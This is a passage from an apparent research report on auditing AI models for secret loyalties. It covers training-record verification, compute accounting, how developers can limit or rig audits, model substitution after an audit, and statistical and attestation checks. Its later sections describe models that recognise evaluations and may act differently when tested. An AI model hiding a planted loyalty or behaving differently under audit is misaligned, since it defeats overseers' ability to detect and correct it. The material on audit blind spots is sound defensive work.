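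The fast version depends on scrambled software that runs alongside the training and signs the records. Liu and Sharma assume that the developer can't forge the software's behavior or extract its code. That is a strong assumption, because the developer owns the machines and its leaders may be guilty.

A cryptographic proof of the whole calculation would avoid that assumption, but it is far too slow. Liu and Sharma cite a system that needs up to a second per update for a model with 10 million weights. If the time grew in proportion to the number of weights, one update of a trillion-weight model could take more than a day, and training takes hundreds of thousands of updates.

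A perfect match also doesn't mean the data is clean. If the developer declares the poisoned documents along with everything else, every segment will pass. Re-running is still useful because it forces a guilty developer either to declare the documents, where a search might find them, or to leave them out and risk a mismatch.

Reinforcement learning is a bigger gap, and Choi and colleagues say their protocol doesn't apply to it. In this stage the model learns from its own attempts at tasks, so the data doesn't exist before training and can't be used to set the random seed. A developer could log every attempt and its score so that an auditor can repeat the updates, but the auditor would also have to establish that the logged attempts were genuine.

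### Counting the computing power

An auditor can also look for undeclared training by accounting for the developer's computing power. The auditor works out how much computing the developer's chips could have done, subtracts the declared work, and asks about the remainder.

This example uses a hypothetical model with a trillion active weights (the weights it uses for each token), whose pretraining took 5 × 10²⁵ operations. Somebody then fine-tunes it on 60 million tokens, or 60,000 conversations of 1,000 tokens each. Lamerton and Roger used about that many conversations to create the loyalty in their far smaller model. At six operations per weight for each token, the fine-tuning takes 6 × 10¹² × 6 × 10⁷ = 3.6 × 10²⁰ operations. The table is based on an assumed speed of 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second for each chip, which is 40% of the speed that Shavit uses for Nvidia's H100.

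| Training | Operations | Chip-hours | Share of the pretraining run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared pretraining on 8.3 trillion tokens | 5 × 10²⁵ | 35 million | 100% |
| Undeclared training on another trillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁴ | 4.2 million | 12% |
| Undeclared fine-tuning on 60 million tokens | 3.6 × 10²⁰ | 250 | 0.0007% |

The developer would have trouble explaining away 4.2 million chip-hours, but a company with 100,000 chips uses 250 chip-hours in nine seconds. Even if the auditor could account for the pretraining run to within 1%, the margin of error would be about 1,400 times the compute used for the fine-tuning. The real margin would probably be wider, because failed runs, experiments and customers' requests use the same chips.

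Shavit proposes a check that relies less on the company's own accounts. At random moments, each chip would store a fingerprint of the portion of the weights in its memory, and the developer would have to show which declared run produced it. If each chip does this once every ten days on average, as in Shavit's examples, the pretraining run leaves around 145,000 fingerprints. The fine-tuning leaves one on average and has about a one in three chance of leaving none. Shavit says the framework doesn't cover small training runs. The method also isn't ready for use, since *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) put this kind of logging one to five years away.

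Compute records can therefore expose a large undeclared run, but not a small one. They also cannot reveal poisoned examples that replaced ordinary text in a declared run, because the substitution takes no extra computing power.

To find a small training run, the auditor needs a list of individual jobs. The auditor can narrow it to the jobs that opened a checkpoint of the released model and saved new weights. There should be far fewer of these than of all jobs on the company's machines, and somebody should be able to explain each one.

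The small size of fine-tuning does have one advantage for an auditor, who could repeat every declared fine-tuning run on fixed examples and only sample the pretraining. Re-running all of the fine-tuning in the table would take 250 chip-hours, while re-running just 1% of the pretraining would take about 350,000.

### Records that nobody can quietly rewrite

Reconstructing how a model was trained depends on records that the auditee has kept, possibly for years. Banerjee and Aarne recommend write-once storage for data sets, which lets people add and read files but not alter or delete them. They also recommend that several people approve any change to a data set and any release of a new model, and that the company periodically recompute the fingerprints of its data to detect changes.

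A log can be protected in a similar way by making each entry's fingerprint depend on the one before it:

*h*ₜ = *H*(*h*ₜ₋₁, entry *t*).

Altering an old entry changes every later fingerprint, so an auditor who holds only the last fingerprint can detect the change. For checkpoints, the training system can sign each fingerprint with a secret key as it saves the file. The signature links the checkpoint to whoever controls the key, so it is useful only if the suspect doesn't control it.

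These measures work best against a lone insider. Davidson and colleagues recommend that several people review all the code, but point out that two of them could conspire. A chief executive may be able to replace the reviewers, get the keys and order new drives. Davidson and colleagues also recommend saving a fingerprint of the finished model in several safe places. If the leadership is a suspect, someone outside the company, such as an auditor or a regulator, has to hold at least one copy. The company has little reason to refuse on grounds of secrecy, because nobody can reconstruct the weights from a fingerprint.

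A chain of fingerprints shows that nobody has changed the entries since they were written, but not that the entries were true. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) describes a training ledger of this type and says it isn't meant to prove each training step correct. The auditor still has to re-run some of the training to check the entries.

For the same reason, the outside party should receive fingerprints of the data, code and settings before training starts, and of each checkpoint as the company saves it. Data that arrives later, such as the model's attempts in reinforcement learning, should be fingerprinted as soon as it exists, and the outside party should receive those fingerprints right away. If a company hears in June that an audit is coming and presents a complete, signed history on write-once drives in July, the auditor knows only that nobody has altered it since July. The auditor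 should choose what to re-run only after the company has submitted the fingerprints. Shavit adds that auditors can keep some of their tests secret, so that a developer has to commit to a history without knowing how they will examine it.

The main expense is storing the checkpoints. Banerjee and Aarne would like a record of every step that might include the weights before and after, the gradients, the settings, the random seeds and the batch, but they expect major storage bottlenecks. Jia and colleagues give a simple formula for the checkpoints:

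storage = (number of steps / *k*) × size of one checkpoint.

To resume training exactly, a developer has to save the optimizer's running averages as well as the weights. Together they take about 12 bytes per weight in a common setup, so a checkpoint of a model with a trillion weights would take up 12 terabytes. The table assumes 500,000 training steps and a price of $20 per terabyte per month.

| What the developer keeps | Storage | Cost per month |
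|---|---|---|
| A checkpoint for every step | 6 million terabytes | $120 million |
| A checkpoint for every 1,000 steps | 6,000 terabytes | $120,000 |
| All of the training text, at 4 bytes per token | 33 terabytes | About $660 |
| A 32-byte fingerprint for every step | 16 megabytes | Less than a cent |

Storing every checkpoint is impractical, but a company that can afford 35 million chip-hours can afford $120,000 a month to store some of them. It can also keep all the training text for less than the cost of storing three checkpoints. Fine-tuning is short enough to save in full. Processing its 60 million tokens in batches of a million would take only 60 steps, and storing a checkpoint from each would cost about $14,000 a month.

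Fingerprints take up so little space that the developer can send the outside party one for every training step, although calculating them slows training somewhat. They can't replace the checkpoints, because an auditor can't resume training from a fingerprint. But if the developer later deletes a checkpoint, the outside copy of its fingerprint proves that the checkpoint existed, and the auditor can ask who deleted it and why.

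## How can the audited party limit what an audit finds?

A developer that sends an outside party the fingerprint of every checkpoint still decides which checkpoint an auditor tests. Brundage and colleagues report that AI companies currently grant access to non-public material through individually negotiated contracts, and can influence when an assessment takes place, what it covers and what anyone publishes about it. Any of these decisions can lead a careful and honest auditor to a false conclusion about the minister's assistant.

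| What the auditee decides | What people might wrongly conclude |
|---|---|
| Which model and checkpoint the auditor receives | That the assistant treats all ministers alike, although the auditor tested a version that no civil servant uses |
| Which documents and data samples the auditor sees | That the training data contains nothing odd about the minister, although the odd documents lay outside the sample |
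| When the audit happens and how long it lasts | That the assistant is always even-handed, although the auditor never tested it under election conditions |
| What the audit covers | That all the company's models are clean, although the auditor examined only the public chatbot |
| Which staff may speak | That nobody at the company had doubts, although the engineer with doubts was not on the interview list |
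| How much the company learns about the tests beforehand | That 3,000 clean test conversations predict clean briefings, although the company had seen the questions |
| Which tools the auditor must use | That a search of the data found nothing, although the search tool covered only part of the data |
| What the auditor may publish | That the audit found no serious problem, although the public summary leaves out the problem it found |

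A narrow scope can limit what an audit finds even when everything in the report is correct. A developer runs many models, including internal research models, previews for partners and versions for particular customers. Brundage and colleagues use the term "portfolio blindness" for the mistake of auditing the most visible model and treating it as typical. An audit of the public chatbot, for example, would leave out a customer version such as the government's assistant. Brundage and colleagues also warn of "configuration drift", where the weights stay the same but the company changes the system prompt, the filters or the routing, so the findings go out of date within days or weeks. Both problems also arise in honest companies, which makes them hard to tell apart from deliberate evasion.

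Time limits matter because subtle favoritism takes many queries to detect. At 290 summaries per minister, comparing five ministers takes 1,450 queries for each possible activation condition. An auditor with two weeks and a limit of 2,000 queries a day can make 28,000 queries, enough to test 19 of the 50 conditions listed earlier. The other 31 go untested, even if the developer set both limits for ordinary business reasons.

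A company can limit an audit just as much by choosing whom the auditors interview. If it wants to hide something, it can offer people who know nothing about it and will answer every question truthfully. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors at the higher levels of their scheme to be able to interview anyone relevant, and want whistleblowers to have protected channels and rewards.

An auditor's questions can also reveal whom the auditor suspects. Anyone at the company who can read the queries will notice if most of them concern one minister. In a January 2026 note for Forethought, Davidson says attackers might gain a very strong advantage if they can practice against the defender's auditing techniques. He thinks that if experiments confirm this, companies should keep some details of their audits from their own staff.

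The auditor's tools are a less obvious problem. Davidson and colleagues suggest that outside auditors could query sensitive data through an AI system that can't leak confidential information. That would protect the company's secrets, but if the company supplies the system, the auditor sees that data only through a model from the company under suspicion. They also worry that auditors will have weaker AI than the leading company and so miss loyalties that better tools would find.

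Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, which differ in how much the auditor takes on trust. An audit at the lowest level lasts a few weeks to a few months and might cost $300,000 to $600,000. The auditor largely accepts what the company says and can't detect intentional concealment. At the second level, the auditor spends months gathering direct evidence but still assumes that the samples are representative and that nobody is actively deceiving them. An audit at the third level lasts years, gives auditors authority to examine any system or decision, and should catch most concealment. The fourth level adds unannounced inspections and several independent teams, and is meant to withstand a determined deceiver. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered the third level very difficult at best and the fourth infeasible. An auditor who suspects the company's leadership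 would need at least the third level.

### Volkswagen's emissions tests

For years, Volkswagen passed official tests with cars that behaved differently when customers drove them. A manufacturer needs a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to sell a car in the United States. According to Volkswagen's 2017 plea agreement with the U.S. Department of Justice, the application includes results from a published test procedure and a description of every device that can alter the emission controls. Regulators issued the certificates based on what Volkswagen's employees told them. The company therefore knew the test in advance and supplied much of the evidence.

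About 590,000 diesel cars from model years 2009 to 2016 contained software that detected emissions tests and fully turned on the emissions controls only during those tests. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, according to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*.

In March 2014, researchers at West Virginia University published road measurements that differed substantially from the laboratory results. Regulators then questioned Volkswagen for more than 18 months. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion* describes a strategy "to disclose as little as possible". Employees gave regulators test results, data and presentations that pointed to innocent technical faults. They also said a software update would improve durability and emissions, when it switched the emission controls off sooner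 on the road. Volkswagen later pleaded guilty to three felonies, including obstruction of justice, because employees had destroyed documents.

The full extent of Volkswagen's use of the software emerged slowly, even after the EPA accused the company. On November 2, 2015, the agency issued a notice about certain 3.0-liter diesel cars from model years 2014 to 2016. Volkswagen officials did not tell the agency until November 19 that the software had been in all the company's American 3.0-liter diesels since 2009.

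The regulators and Volkswagen's customers had cars with the same software, which recognized the emissions test and lowered emissions during it. An AI model might likewise behave differently when it recognizes an audit. Volkswagen couldn't control where other people drove the cars, and an AI auditor can similarly use the production service as an ordinary customer, without telling the developer. This would work less well on a narrow loyalty, which might affect few interactions, than on Volkswagen's software, which raised emissions during all normal driving.

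### Llama 4 on the LMArena ranking

In the other case, the developer submitted a different version of the product. When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it advertised a high score on LMArena (also known as Chatbot Arena), a website where users vote for the better of two anonymous replies. Willison's *Llama 4* quotes the announcement, which credited the score of 1417 to an "experimental chat version" of the Maverick model.

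The experimental version of Maverick ranked second on LMArena. The standard version, which Meta released publicly, ranked 32nd when LMArena tested it, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). Models' scores were often close, so the 30-place drop probably exaggerates the difference in quality. LMArena published more than 2,000 comparisons, in which the experimental version tended to write long, heavily formatted replies with many emoticons.

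When the news site The Verge asked about this, Meta said it experimented with many versions and had optimized this one for chat. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* reports the reply and notes in Meta's favor that LMArena's rules did not specifically forbid custom versions and that Meta had put "Experimental" in the model's name. But Meta had not mentioned there that the result didn't apply to the freely available model. In a statement that Willison (2025) reposted, LMArena said Meta should have made the customization clearer and announced tighter policies.

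Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, denied a separate accusation that the company had trained the models on test questions. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports that Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times in January 2026 that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. LeCun was leaving to start his own company and was openly critical of Meta, but his account fits what LMArena found.

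Outsiders could discover the mismatch because Meta had published the standard version's weights, so LMArena could run it. They couldn't do this with a model that only its developer can run. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) notes that LMArena gave no guarantee that the version on its ranking was the one the developer offered to customers.

They also identified 27 versions that Meta had tested there privately before the release. Several of these researchers disclose that they work for Cohere, a competitor with models on the same ranking. A developer that can test many versions and reveal only the best score will tend to look better than it is. If 27 versions were equally good, and chance moved each score with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score would be about 20 points too high on average.

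The same kind of selection could make an audit worthless. Suppose an audit has a 60% chance of catching a certain loyalty, and a developer commissions five independent audits but publishes only one report. The chance that at least one of the five finds nothing is

1 − 0.6⁵ ≈ 92%.

Singh and colleagues want LMArena to publish every score permanently. An equivalent rule would require auditors to announce each audit before it starts, so that readers can ask about any whose results are never published.

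The Volkswagen and Meta cases show how easily people mistake a result from one version or mode of a product for a result about the product itself. Neither company was hiding a loyalty, though. Volkswagen wanted to sell diesel cars that couldn't meet the standard, and Meta got a better ranking.

### Which culprit controls what

The Volkswagen supervisors in the plea agreement were senior employees below the parent company's management board, but together they had enough influence over the engines and the answers to regulators to keep the deception going for years. Auditors therefore need to know which decisions a culprit can make, and job titles are only a rough guide to that.

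The table gives a likely division for four culprits, assuming that the lone insider is an engineer or manager without power over the whole company and that the outside attacker has broken into some of the company's systems.

| Control | Leaders acting together | One insider | Outside attacker | Government pressing the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model and checkpoint | Yes | Only if their job includes handling the model | Only with access to the right systems | Through the company |
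| Documents and data | Yes | Records in their own area | Some files | Can declare material secret |
| Timing and length | Yes | Can cause small delays | No | Through the company or by order |
| Scope | Yes | Only if colleagues ask their advice | No | Can exclude its own version |
| Staff interviews | Yes | Can only mislead in their own | No | Can forbid staff to talk |
| Knowledge of the tests | Yes | If they help with the audit | If they can read internal messages | If the company has to pass it on |
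| Tools | Yes | If they maintain them | Possibly, by tampering | Through the company |
| Publication | Often, by contract | No | No | Can restrict it by law |

If one insider or an outside attacker planted the loyalty, an honest company's leaders are on the auditor's side and can open every record, lift the query limit and order staff to cooperate. But they may unknowingly put the culprit in charge of helping the auditor, since the person who knows the most about the training data is a natural choice for the job. The auditor can reduce this risk by telling only a few people at the company what the tests are.

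These two cases can overlap. Davidson and colleagues think major foreign adversaries will probably have insiders in each other's top AI projects, and that a few insiders could accomplish a lot if a large hacking effort supported them. An intelligence service with a well-placed employee would have the controls listed in both columns.

A government poses a different problem, because the company may want the auditor to succeed but be unable to say so. In the invented case, the minister's office might insist that its version of the assistant is confidential and that only the public one may go to an auditor. The company's leaders could then share everything they are allowed to and still leave out the model that matters. Davidson and colleagues add that if a government controls AI development closely enough, its senior officials effectively become the project's executives. The last column would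 then look much like the first. Brundage and colleagues suggest that their highest level of assurance may require auditors from more than one jurisdiction, which would make it harder for a single government to silence them all.

At the start of an audit, nobody outside the company knows whether its leaders are responsible for any hidden loyalty. An auditor who assumes they are honest will share test plans and accept the company's samples, and both would be mistakes if the leaders were responsible. But treating every company as guilty would lose the auditor a lot of willing help. It seems sensible to accept all the help on offer but to base the conclusion on evidence that the company's leaders couldn't have chosen or changed.

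### Honest reasons to refuse access

Companies without any hidden loyalty also restrict auditors, often for good reasons. Someone who copies a model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards. Training data and logs can contain legally protected private information. Trade-secret protections limit what a company can share, and export controls may bar foreign nationals on the audit team from seeing some material. Brundage and colleagues mention that an auditor with several AI companies as clients might carry information from one to another. Theft is also a concern, since at least two leading AI companies have had research secrets stolen.

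A refusal is therefore weak evidence of guilt. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 5% chance that a company's leaders planted a loyalty. If 80% of honest companies and 95% of guilty ones would refuse to hand over the weights, a refusal should raise the estimate only to about 6%.

A refusal is stronger evidence of guilt when honest companies would rarely make it. Suppose the auditor offers to test the government's version of the assistant on the company's own premises, under a confidentiality agreement. If only 5% of honest companies would refuse this, compared with 50% of guilty ones, a refusal should raise the estimated chance that the company is guilty from 5% to about 34%. These percentages are invented, but they show why an auditor should first offer a way around the company's stated concern. Methods for protecting secrets during an audit help because each one that works removes an honest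 reason to refuse.

Brundage and colleagues say auditors should draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without adequate justification, and that an independent party should arbitrate disputes. They cite standards from financial auditing, where an auditor who can't get enough evidence may qualify the opinion or decline to give one. This suits a search for loyalties quite well, because an auditor who couldn't test the government's version can say so without accusing anyone, and readers will know that the finding doesn't cover that version.

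### A different model after the audit

Even if a company gives auditors everything they ask for and a thorough audit finds its model clean, somebody may still be able to replace the model the next day. In his note for Forethought, Davidson distinguishes three situations by whether a company can prevent such a replacement and whether it tracks its training data.

| Situation | Prevents swapping of a widely deployed model | Audits the trained model | Tracks all training data so that nobody can tamper with it | Davidson's view of the risk |
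|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | Yes | Yes | Yes | Lower, because the defender has a strong advantage |
| Plan B | Yes | Yes | No | Much higher |
| Plan C | No | Yes | No | Highest |

Davidson counts a change of prompt or weights as a swap. In January 2026 he suspected that the leading companies were in Plan C, a more pessimistic view than Kwon's. He offered no evidence for this and hoped the situation would change. He also thought companies would more likely than not reach Plan A before poisoned training data could cause a catastrophe, because very capable AI could speed up the engineering.

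The difference between Plans B and C matters so much because an audit reduces only one of two risks. Let *a* be the chance that the audited model has a loyalty, *d* the chance that the audit detects it, and *s* the chance that somebody later substitutes a loyal model. When *a* and *s* are small, the chance that users end up with a loyal model is roughly

*a*(1 − *d*) + *s*.

With *a* at 5% and *s* at 2%, an audit that catches 90% of loyalties leaves a risk of 2.5%, and one that catches 99% leaves 2.05%. Almost all of that 2.05% comes from substitution, which no examination of the original model can reduce. *s* is also fixed in the formula, though better audits would give a culprit more reason to choose substitution. Davidson thinks swapping in a loyal model could be much easier than a sophisticated attack on the training data.

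He calls Plan C "a pure infosec problem" and would give it about 5% of additional research effort, compared with 55% for Plan B and 40% for Plan A. For Plans A and B, he proposes contests similar to Anthropic's auditing game. In Plan B, where the attacker is much stronger, he would consider giving the defenders extra help, such as more computing power, the last move, or permission to test for the specific hidden goal.

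Davidson's plans are for the company to carry out, so they protect against its leaders only if the leaders can't undo them. Davidson and colleagues therefore want security measures that hold even against the most senior insiders. They concede that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards, but expect this to be harder once the safeguards are well established and cost little to run. In the case of the minister's assistant, a replacement model would need to be in place only for the week before an election, so somebody outside the company has to keep checking which model the civil servants are using.

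## How can an auditor know that the audited model is the one people use?

An auditor can check by opening ordinary customer accounts, asking the production service the same questions they asked through the audit endpoint (the connection the company set up for them), and comparing the answers. Road measurements exposed Volkswagen in much the same way, and LMArena exposed the Llama 4 mismatch by testing the version Meta had released.

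The endpoint is better for detailed work because the company can provide output probabilities there, let the auditor control the chat format and raise the usual query limits. But the company also knows that every request to the endpoint comes from an auditor, and it chooses which model answers.

An ordinary account gives the auditor fewer controls, but its answers pass through the same system prompt, filters and routing as other customers' answers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) paid less than a dollar for the queries in each audit when they tested commercial services in *Model Equality Testing*. Labor probably costs more, because someone must set up accounts that look like different customers and spread the queries over time.

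Testing through both the endpoint and ordinary accounts tells the auditor whether findings from the endpoint apply to other users. If the minister's assistant softens 20% of critical summaries for every minister on the endpoint, but 30% for one minister on ordinary accounts, the auditor has found favoritism, and the company also has to explain why auditors get different answers. Detecting this 10-point gap takes about 290 summaries from each source.

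Some differences between the audited model's behavior and that of the model people use have innocent causes, such as an endpoint that lacks the production system prompt. The auditor should ask the company to list all such differences in setup before the comparison starts, when the company doesn't yet know which ones it could use to excuse a mismatch.

### A rigged audit endpoint

In *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing*, Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues (2023) calculated how much a second source helps. They imagine a company with a biased decision model that must give a regulator access to an endpoint. The company changes just enough of the endpoint's answers to pass the fairness test. The researchers prove that an auditor who sees only the endpoint can't detect this with any number of queries, because the altered answers look exactly like those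 of a fair model.

The auditor therefore also collects decisions from the public interface. The two sources may take different inputs. For example, a hiring tool's endpoint might have a field for gender, while its public form accepts only a résumé with a name on it. The auditor has to guess the gender from the name, which the researchers' rule did correctly 94.2% of the time. Wrong guesses would produce some mismatches even if the company were honest, so the auditor accuses it only if there are more mismatches than wrong guesses can explain.

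The researchers simulated both sources with a simple statistical model that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000. It gave women a favorable prediction only 24% as often as men, below the 80% that the fairness rule required. To appear fair, the simulated company had to flip about 32% of the unfavorable answers about women. An auditor with 750 queries who used 127 of them for cross-checks had a 70% chance of catching this. About 340 cross-checks made detection practically certain but left fewer queries for measuring the bias.

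These numbers are encouraging for an auditor looking for widespread bias. But random cross-checks would almost certainly miss a narrow loyalty, so the auditor would have to cross-check the situations that seem most likely to activate it.

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues also prove that the auditor must not let the company supply the expected rate of mismatches, because the company could then hide any amount of tampering by claiming that its service is naturally inconsistent.

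### Comparing two language models

A language model can answer the same question differently each time, so a single mismatch doesn't show that two services run different models. The auditor has to compare many answers from each service. Gao and colleagues propose a method for doing this.

1. Choose a set of prompts. They used 25 snippets of Wikipedia in five languages and asked for a continuation of up to 50 tokens.
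2. Collect about ten answers per prompt from each service, which gives 250 answers from each.
3. Score the similarity of any two answers to the same prompt by counting the positions where they have the same token.
4. Calculate the average similarity within service A, within service B, and between the two. The distance between the services is

   distance = (average within A) + (average within B) − 2 × (average between A and B).

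5. Shuffle the answers randomly between the two services and recalculate the distance, perhaps 1,000 times. If the real distance is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, conclude that the services differ.

If both services run the same model in the same way, an answer from A resembles the answers from B as much as it resembles other answers from A, and the distance is close to zero. Gao and colleagues applied the method to 31 commercial endpoints that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven differed from the weights Meta had published, some by as much as a different model would. The test can't show why these endpoints differed, and companies have ordinary reasons to alter a model, such as compressing the weights to save money.

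Substitution is harder to detect when a provider swaps the model for only some requests. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that the same test did no better than chance when a provider answered only 20% of requests with a compressed version of the model. The paper also points out that a provider could recognize well-known test questions and send just those to the genuine model, so an auditor should write new prompts.

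Newer methods are meant to allow for harmless differences in settings such as temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks its words. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) scores how improbable each reply would be if the advertised model had written it, adjusts for temperature across the whole batch, and then counts the replies that are still very improbable. The method in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) is also meant to flag a different model without flagging the same model at a slightly different temperature.

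Two other methods detect changes in a single service over time. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) repeatedly send the single letter "x" and record the probabilities for the first token of the reply. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) don't need access to probabilities. They search for prompts where two next tokens are almost exactly tied, because even a tiny change in the weights will shift the model's output toward one of them.

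| Method | What the auditor needs | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Text from both services | 250 replies from each | Median detection rate of 77% for compressed or watermarked models, with 5% false alarms |
| *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* | Text | 80 samples | Flags a different model 78% of the time, and the same model at a nearby temperature 8% of the time |
| Mei and colleagues | Text, and the weights of the advertised model | 200 replies, 10% of them from a substitute | Detection rate of at least 69% in 13 of 16 settings, with at most 6.9% false alarms on 26 honest endpoints |
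| Chauvin and colleagues, 2025 | Output probabilities | 10 one-token replies from each version | AUC of 0.92 |
| Chauvin and colleagues, 2026 | Text | 15 one-token replies, compared with 250 stored ones | AUC of 0.90 |

AUC is the chance that a method gives a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The rows are not directly comparable because each paper tested different changes.

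The averages hide failures that matter for secret loyalties. The method in *API-TAIL* had the most trouble detecting the previous release of the same model. On one platform, with long replies, it caught that substitute at most 7% of the time, even when a quarter of the replies came from it. A version with a secret loyalty might resemble the original even more closely than an older release does. In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, the test also flagged the same model 61% of the time after a change in its reasoning effort (how long it is set to think). An auditor therefore has reason to ask questions after a flag, but only weak evidence of honesty after a pass. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which tested companies that resell access to well-known models, warns against treating a pass as a certificate, since the test covers only the samples it used.

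An auditor can run the monitoring methods all the time, which is necessary to catch a replacement that lasts only for the week before an election. At the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, hourly checks would cost $0.14 a year using probabilities and $2.20 using only text. In more than four months of hourly checks on 189 endpoints, Chauvin and colleagues found 37 suspected changes. They asked four providers about some earlier changes. Two didn't reply, and the other two said they couldn't share details. The text-only method found eight lasting changes on 53 endpoints in 23 days. A provider's public changelog confirmed one, in which requests for an older model went to an entirely different one.

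Both methods have practical limits. Only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a marketplace for model access, returned probabilities. A company could also learn to recognize a customer who keeps sending the letter "x" and give that customer consistent answers, so the auditor should mix these checks with ordinary questions.

### How much text separates two similar models?

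An auditor who can calculate the probabilities that two models assign to each token needs little text to tell the models apart. For each token in a reply, the auditor divides its probability under model A by its probability under model B and takes the logarithm. The average of these log-ratios over text from model A measures how much the models differ, in units called nats. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger report averages between 0.0019 and 0.0043 nats per token when comparing their loyal Qwen models with the originals on ordinary chats.

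Take a difference of *D* = 0.004 nats. If model A wrote the text, the sum of the log-ratios over *n* tokens will average *nD*. If model B wrote it, the sum will average about −*nD*. For two models this similar, the standard deviation is about √(2*nD*) in both cases. The auditor decides for A if the sum is positive and for B if it is negative. To be wrong only 5% of the time in each direction, the auditor needs averages that lie 1.645 standard deviations from zero:

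*nD* / √(2*nD*) = 1.645, so *n* = 2 × 1.645² / *D* ≈ 1,350 tokens.

That is roughly 1,000 English words, or a few long replies. The calculation assumes that the log-ratios are independent and their sum is roughly normally distributed. Neighboring words in real text are not independent, so a careful auditor would collect several times as much text.

The calculation also assumes that the auditor has both models, which is a harder requirement to meet. An auditor usually has the audited model and wants to know whether an unknown model has replaced it. The auditor can then only calculate how well the text fits the audited model, as in *API-TAIL*, or compare text samples from the two services. Using text alone, Gao and colleagues typically missed almost a quarter of the altered models, even with up to 12,500 tokens from each side, though the alterations were not loyalties.

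A positive result would show that the models differ, but not that one of them is loyal to anybody. A security patch or a new formatting style could easily produce a difference of 0.004 nats. The test is useful because it gives the auditor grounds to demand the production version and examine it instead.

A negative result has a similar limit. If a loyalty activates only on a secret password, everyday replies may hardly change. The auditor would need about 135,000 tokens to detect a difference of 0.00004 nats, and if ordinary text didn't differ at all, no amount of it would be enough.

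### Fingerprints and attestation

The auditor could avoid these statistics if the company's hardware produced an attestation, a signed statement of which weights it was running. The auditor first calculates and publishes a fingerprint of the weights they examined. When a customer connects to the service, their software sends a random number. The chip calculates a fingerprint of the program and weights in its protected memory and signs it together with the random number, using a secret key from the chip's manufacturer. The customer's software then checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the auditor's. The random number stops the company from replaying an old attestation.

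Cai and colleagues consider attestation the most robust defense against substitution. In their test with a small Llama model on one Nvidia H100 chip, running the model in protected memory reduced total output by about 3% when 64 requests arrived at once, and the first word of each reply took 16% longer to appear. These slowdowns seem acceptable. The bigger obstacles are that the company has to offer attestation and customers have to trust the chip manufacturer instead of the company. The software around the model also has to be open to inspection, because otherwise nobody outside the company knows what the attested program does.

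An exact fingerprint also tolerates less variation than a statistical test. If a company compresses its weights for everyday use, the compressed model's fingerprint will differ from that of the model it gave the auditor, even if the two behave almost identically. The auditor should therefore ask for the exact files that will go into service.

A matching fingerprint covers only what the chip measured. Banerjee and Aarne count the systems that run a model as part of its integrity, alongside the weights and the training data. Those systems can change a lot while the weights stay the same.

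| What changes | How it could affect the minister's assistant | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | An added sentence tells the assistant to protect the minister | An attestation that covers the prompt as well as the weights |
| Routing | Questions about overspending go to a different model | An attestation for every reply |
| Later updates | The company replaces the audited version a month later | A public list of audited fingerprints, which customers' software checks at each connection |
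| Targeted customers | Only one department gets the altered version | Checks by that department's own software |

The system prompt is a realistic weak point. According to Chauvin and colleagues, the version of Grok on X ran with a modified system prompt in three incidents in 2025. Its developer blamed rogue employees for two and a bad update for the third. A fingerprint of the weights alone would not have revealed these changes, but text-based tests can detect changes of this kind. Mei and colleagues tested a provider that openly adds its own system prompt, and their method flagged it in 79% of audits with short replies and 99% with longer ones.

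Routing errors can also go unnoticed. Chauvin and colleagues note that infrastructure faults at Anthropic in 2025 affected up to 16% of requests to one of its models and went undetected for weeks. These faults were accidental, and the company presumably wanted to find them.

Targeting is the hardest of the four for outsiders to detect. If a company gave an altered model to 1% of its customers at random, an auditor with 20 accounts would have an 18% chance of receiving it on at least one, and would need 299 accounts for a 95% chance. If the company gave it only to a single government department, no number of outside accounts would reveal it.

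### Models that recognize a test

Comparing the audit endpoint with ordinary accounts can't expose a model that detects audit questions. If the minister's assistant behaves well whenever a prompt looks like a test, it will do so on both, and the answers will match.

Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognize that it is being tested, is now common in the leading models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes Anthropic's figures for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit, tools that read the model's internals indicated that it took the situation for a test and let this shape a substantive choice. The figure for three earlier models was between 32% and 36%. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly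 the American level in a few months.

These figures don't show that the models behave worse when nobody is testing them. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, awareness of being tested changes Mythos 5.2's behavior. A model could notice a test and still act as it would have otherwise, which is what Anthropic asks of Claude.

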